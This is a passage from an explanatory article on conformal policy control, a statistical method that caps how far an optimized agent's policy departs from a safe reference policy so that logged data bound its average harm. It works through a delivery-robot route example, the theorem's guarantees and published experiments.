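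The new case also gets a weight, which can make the interval infinite far from the data. Suppose 99 past trips each have a weight of 1 and the new trip has a weight of 15, because the agent is 15 times as likely to choose it as the old policy was. The new trip then holds 13% of the total weight. A 90% interval can leave out only 10%, so it has to include every possible value. This correctly reflects how little information the log contains about such a trip.

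Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on fluorescent proteins for which other researchers had measured all 8,192 variants, so they could check every interval against the true brightness. The 90% intervals contained the true value between about 90% and 92.4% of the time. But with only 96 training proteins and the boldest design setting, many intervals covered the whole range of brightness in the data. In a second test, on the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy, more than 17% of the boldest designs had infinite intervals.

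That work covers a single round of design. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extended the theory to agents that keep choosing new data. They weight each observation by the probability that it arrived last, given the full set of observations without their order. Calculating this exactly requires adding up the probabilities of every possible order, and 20 observations have more than two quintillion orders. Their practical version accounts only for the agent's most recent few choices. It kept its coverage over 70 steps of active learning, while the existing methods they compared it with fell below the target.

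Some of the intervals in Prinster and colleagues' protein experiments were still infinite, but they found that they could keep the intervals finite by limiting how far the agent's choices moved from earlier data. If a company tries several policies and adopts the one with the best intervals, it can't rely on the coverage guarantee, because that choice also depends on the data and the guarantee doesn't account for it.

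### Capping the new policy

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. The method relies on the agent knowing exactly how likely each of its policies is to take an action, even though it doesn't know how the world will respond. If the world stays the same, only these probabilities differ between the old policy's log and what the new policy will encounter.

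The method starts with a reference policy $\pi_0$, whose average harm is at most a tolerance $\alpha$, and an optimized policy $\pi_t$, which may be dangerous. It mixes them by capping the ratio of their probabilities at a number $\beta$:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x) = \frac{\min\big(\pi_t(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big)}{\psi(\beta)}$$

where $\psi(\beta)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With a low enough cap, the result is the reference policy. With a high enough cap, it is the optimized policy.

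The limit on average harm holds however the optimized policy was produced. The harm model no longer has to be right, because the calibration uses recorded harm instead of the model's predictions. A faulty harm model may have shaped the policy, and the robot may perform badly as a result, but the limit still holds.

Suppose the delivery robot can cross a park by a paved path, a cobbled lane or a grass shortcut, and harm means that something in the load breaks. The reference policy takes the paved path on 80% of trips, the lane on 18% and the shortcut on 2%. The optimized policy favors speed, so its shares are 10%, 50% and 40%. With a cap of 1, each route gets the smaller of its two probabilities, which gives 10%, 18% and 2%. These add up to 30%, so rescaling them to total 100% gives 33%, 60% and 7%.

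The log contains 1,000 trips under the reference policy. Something broke on 16 of the 800 paved trips, 18 of the 180 cobbled trips and 8 of the 20 grass trips. To estimate the harm under a cap of 1, the company weights each trip by how often the capped policy would take that route, divided by how often the reference policy did. The weight is 0.42 for paved trips and 3.33 for the others, so the 42 trips with breakages have a total weight of 93.3 out of 1,000. The company then adds an imaginary harmful trip with the largest weight, 3.33, to stand for the unknown next trip. This gives a cautious estimate of 96.7 out of 1,003.3, or 9.6%.

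| Cap $\beta$ | Paved path | Cobbled lane | Grass shortcut | Cautious estimate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 (reference policy) | 80% | 18% | 2% | 4.3% |
| 1 | 33% | 60% | 7% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 14% | 71% | 14% | 13.8% |
| 20 (optimized policy) | 10% | 50% | 40% | 22.7% |

With a tolerance of 10%, the highest cap that passes is about 1.16. The imaginary trip matters more when data are scarce. With a log a tenth as long and the same breakage rates, the highest passing cap would be about 0.53, and the robot would take the paved path on 48% of trips instead of 30%.

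The robot can use rejection sampling to act on the capped policy. It draws a route from the optimized policy and accepts it with probability $\min(1,\ \beta\pi_0/\pi_t)$. If it rejects the route, it draws again. With a cap of 1, it always accepts the paved path, accepts the lane 36% of the time and accepts the shortcut 5% of the time. This requires no retraining, and the robot never has to calculate $\psi(\beta)$ when it acts, a calculation that would be impractical for a policy that generates long sequences. With caps below 1, drawing from the reference policy and rejecting some of its proposals is faster.

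### Searching from the cautious end

The winner's curse also affects the choice of policy if we estimate the harm at every cap and pick the boldest policy that passes.

If the company tests ten candidate policies, each bolder than the last and each with a true harm rate of 15%, some may pass a 10% tolerance by luck. When the harm estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, each candidate has about an 11% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 67%, and the company would then adopt a policy whose true harm rate exceeds the tolerance.

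Prinster and colleagues instead start at the reference policy and raise the cap step by step, stopping at the first value that fails. The company then adopts an unsafe candidate only if the first unsafe one passes by luck, which has an 11% chance. In practice the gap between the two methods is smaller, because neighboring policies rely on the same logged trips and so have similar errors.

The search can also stop too early, because harm doesn't always rise with the cap. In the table, the share of trips on the cobbled lane rises to 71% and then falls to 50%. If the lane broke something on 15% of trips and the other routes on 1%, the harm rate would be 11% at a cap of 5 but only 8% for the fully optimized policy, which the search would never reach. An earlier method, conformal risk control, avoids this problem by assuming that a more cautious setting never increases the loss, which would be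 false here.

The search doesn't remove all the bias either. For a related problem, where the setting changes the losses instead of the policy, Prinster and colleagues construct a counterexample with three possible cases, two used for calibration and the third as the test. Whichever case is the test, the other two lead the search to the setting where the test case does worst. The average loss is then 1.5 times the tolerance, despite the cautious search and the imaginary worst case. This can happen because replacing one observation changes the chosen setting, so the guarantee has to include a term for that sensitivity.

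### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem limits the expected loss in each round to

$$\mathbb{E}[L_t] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha,\ B-\alpha)\,\epsilon$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss. The instability $\epsilon$ is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration observation replaces another. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the limit is $0.1 + 0.9\times 0.05 = 0.145$. To guarantee 10% at the same instability, the company would have to set the tolerance at about 5.3%.

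In the park example, one more breakage among the 180 cobbled trips would lower the highest passing cap from 1.16 to 1.01, a change of about 14%. Most replacements would swap one uneventful trip for another and change the cap much less. More data generally make the choice of cap more stable.

SafeOpt assumes a limit on how abruptly the real world can change between one setting and the next. Conformal policy control requires only that the agent's own policy change smoothly, and the cap ensures that it does. If the cap doubles, no action's probability can more than double or fall by more than half. The agent can check this without trying any actions, which is an advantage over relying on a guess about streets it has never visited.

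The theorem is much weaker for rare harms. If the tolerance is 1 in 500 and the instability is still 0.05, the limit is 5.2%, or 26 times the tolerance. Keeping the limit below twice the tolerance would require an instability below 0.002. The imaginary harmful trip also means that even the reference policy needs at least 499 real trips to pass, and with exactly 499, none can have caused harm.

### Experiments with tolerable harms

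Prinster and colleagues tested the method on active learning with three datasets, on robot arm motion, aircraft wing noise and medical care use. None of the datasets had a safety constraint, so the researchers made one up, under which records with unusual combinations of features were more likely to count as violations. The learner started with 48 records, mostly typical ones, and then chose ten more, one at a time. It used a randomized form of uncertainty sampling, which tended to pick unusual records.

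With a target of 0.2, the method kept the violation rate under control on all three datasets while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases, the controlled learner ended with a lower error than the uncontrolled one. The test's design may partly explain this, because violating records also had noisier labels, so avoiding them improved the training data. Avoiding danger doesn't usually improve a harm model's training data in this way.

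The calibration set was also tiny, starting at about ten records. With ten equally weighted records, one violation plus the imaginary one gives an estimate of 18%, which passes, while two violations plus the imaginary one give 27%, which doesn't. A learner with so few records stays close to its reference policy.

The harder test was to design sequences of 32 symbols that scored well on an artificial function built to resemble protein design. Any sequence that contained a forbidden pair of neighboring symbols was infeasible, like a protein that cells can't produce. The reference policy was a small language model trained on successful improvements from an earlier search. Over 20 rounds, a training method called direct preference optimization made the model more likely to produce the better of two sequences. Prinster and colleagues chose this method because it was known to produce many infeasible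 sequences.

The share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80% without control, but with control it followed the chosen tolerance and the scores still improved. Tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. This is good evidence that limiting risk doesn't have to slow down a search. But at such a tolerance more than half of the proposals can fail, which is acceptable only because a failed proposal does little harm.

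Another test compared the method with a standard optimizer that learns the constraint from its own data. The standard optimizer exceeded the target violation rate of 0.4 at all three levels of sampling randomness. Adding conformal policy control to the same optimizer kept violations well below the target, with similar or better rewards. The standard optimizer has no setting that corresponds to a tolerated harm rate, so its user would have to find a safe configuration by trial and error.

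### What a limit on average harm allows

The guarantee holds on average over situations, actions and possible logs. With a cap of 1, the robot in the park meets its 10% tolerance and still takes the grass shortcut on 7% of trips, where it breaks something 40% of the time. The company may accept that for groceries, but the robot's good record on the paved path doesn't make the shortcut safer for a pedestrian there. A log can also, by chance, lead to a cap that is too high, and the theorem doesn't limit how often this happens. Seldonian algorithms, an older approach, do limit that probability, but they are more conservative. They return a policy only if the data show with high confidence that it meets the constraint, whereas conformal policy control can sometimes make a policy that would fail this test usable.

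The environment also has to stay the same. If rain turns the grass to mud, the logged trips used a safer shortcut than the one the robot will use now, and no weighting of those trips can fix that. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for changes in the situations the agent meets and recalibrating when they occur, but the robot may already have caused extra harm by then.

In practice, the weights are approximations. After the first round, the log mixes trips from several policies, each of which depended on earlier results, and exact weights again require summing over every possible order. The experiments instead treat all past data as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies. They also take the largest weight from a sample of proposed actions, although an action outside the sample could have a larger one. The theorem covers only exact weights, so the practical version has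 experimental support but no proof of safety. The method also needs the probability of every action under each policy, which isn't available for some policies.

The log has the least information about actions that the reference policy almost never takes. Suppose the park has a fourth route, through a building site, and the reference policy uses it once in 10,000 trips. A log of 1,000 trips has a 90% chance of containing no such trip. With a cap of 1 and roughly the same rescaling as before, the new policy can use the site at most about once in 3,000 trips. This limits the average harm even if nobody knows how dangerous the site is. If every one of those trips broke something, the average harm would rise by only 0.03 percentage points.

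That protection depends on the worst possible loss, $B$. If the site could cause an accident that counts as 10,000 broken deliveries, $B$ is 10,000, and the imaginary trip alone would keep even the reference policy from passing until the log held about 100,000 trips.

The agent can learn about rare actions gradually, because the method allows each round's capped policy to become the next round's reference. If the share of trips through the site could grow 3.3-fold each round, it could go from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 in six rounds, as long as the recorded harm stayed low. However, each new reference policy must itself have an acceptable risk, and the theorem guarantees only that the previous round's risk is at most $\alpha$ plus the instability term.

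This gradual approach can't correct the false alarm about Harbour Street, though. If neither the reference policy nor the optimized policy ever sends the robot there, both probabilities in the formula are zero, so the robot won't go down the street whatever the cap is.
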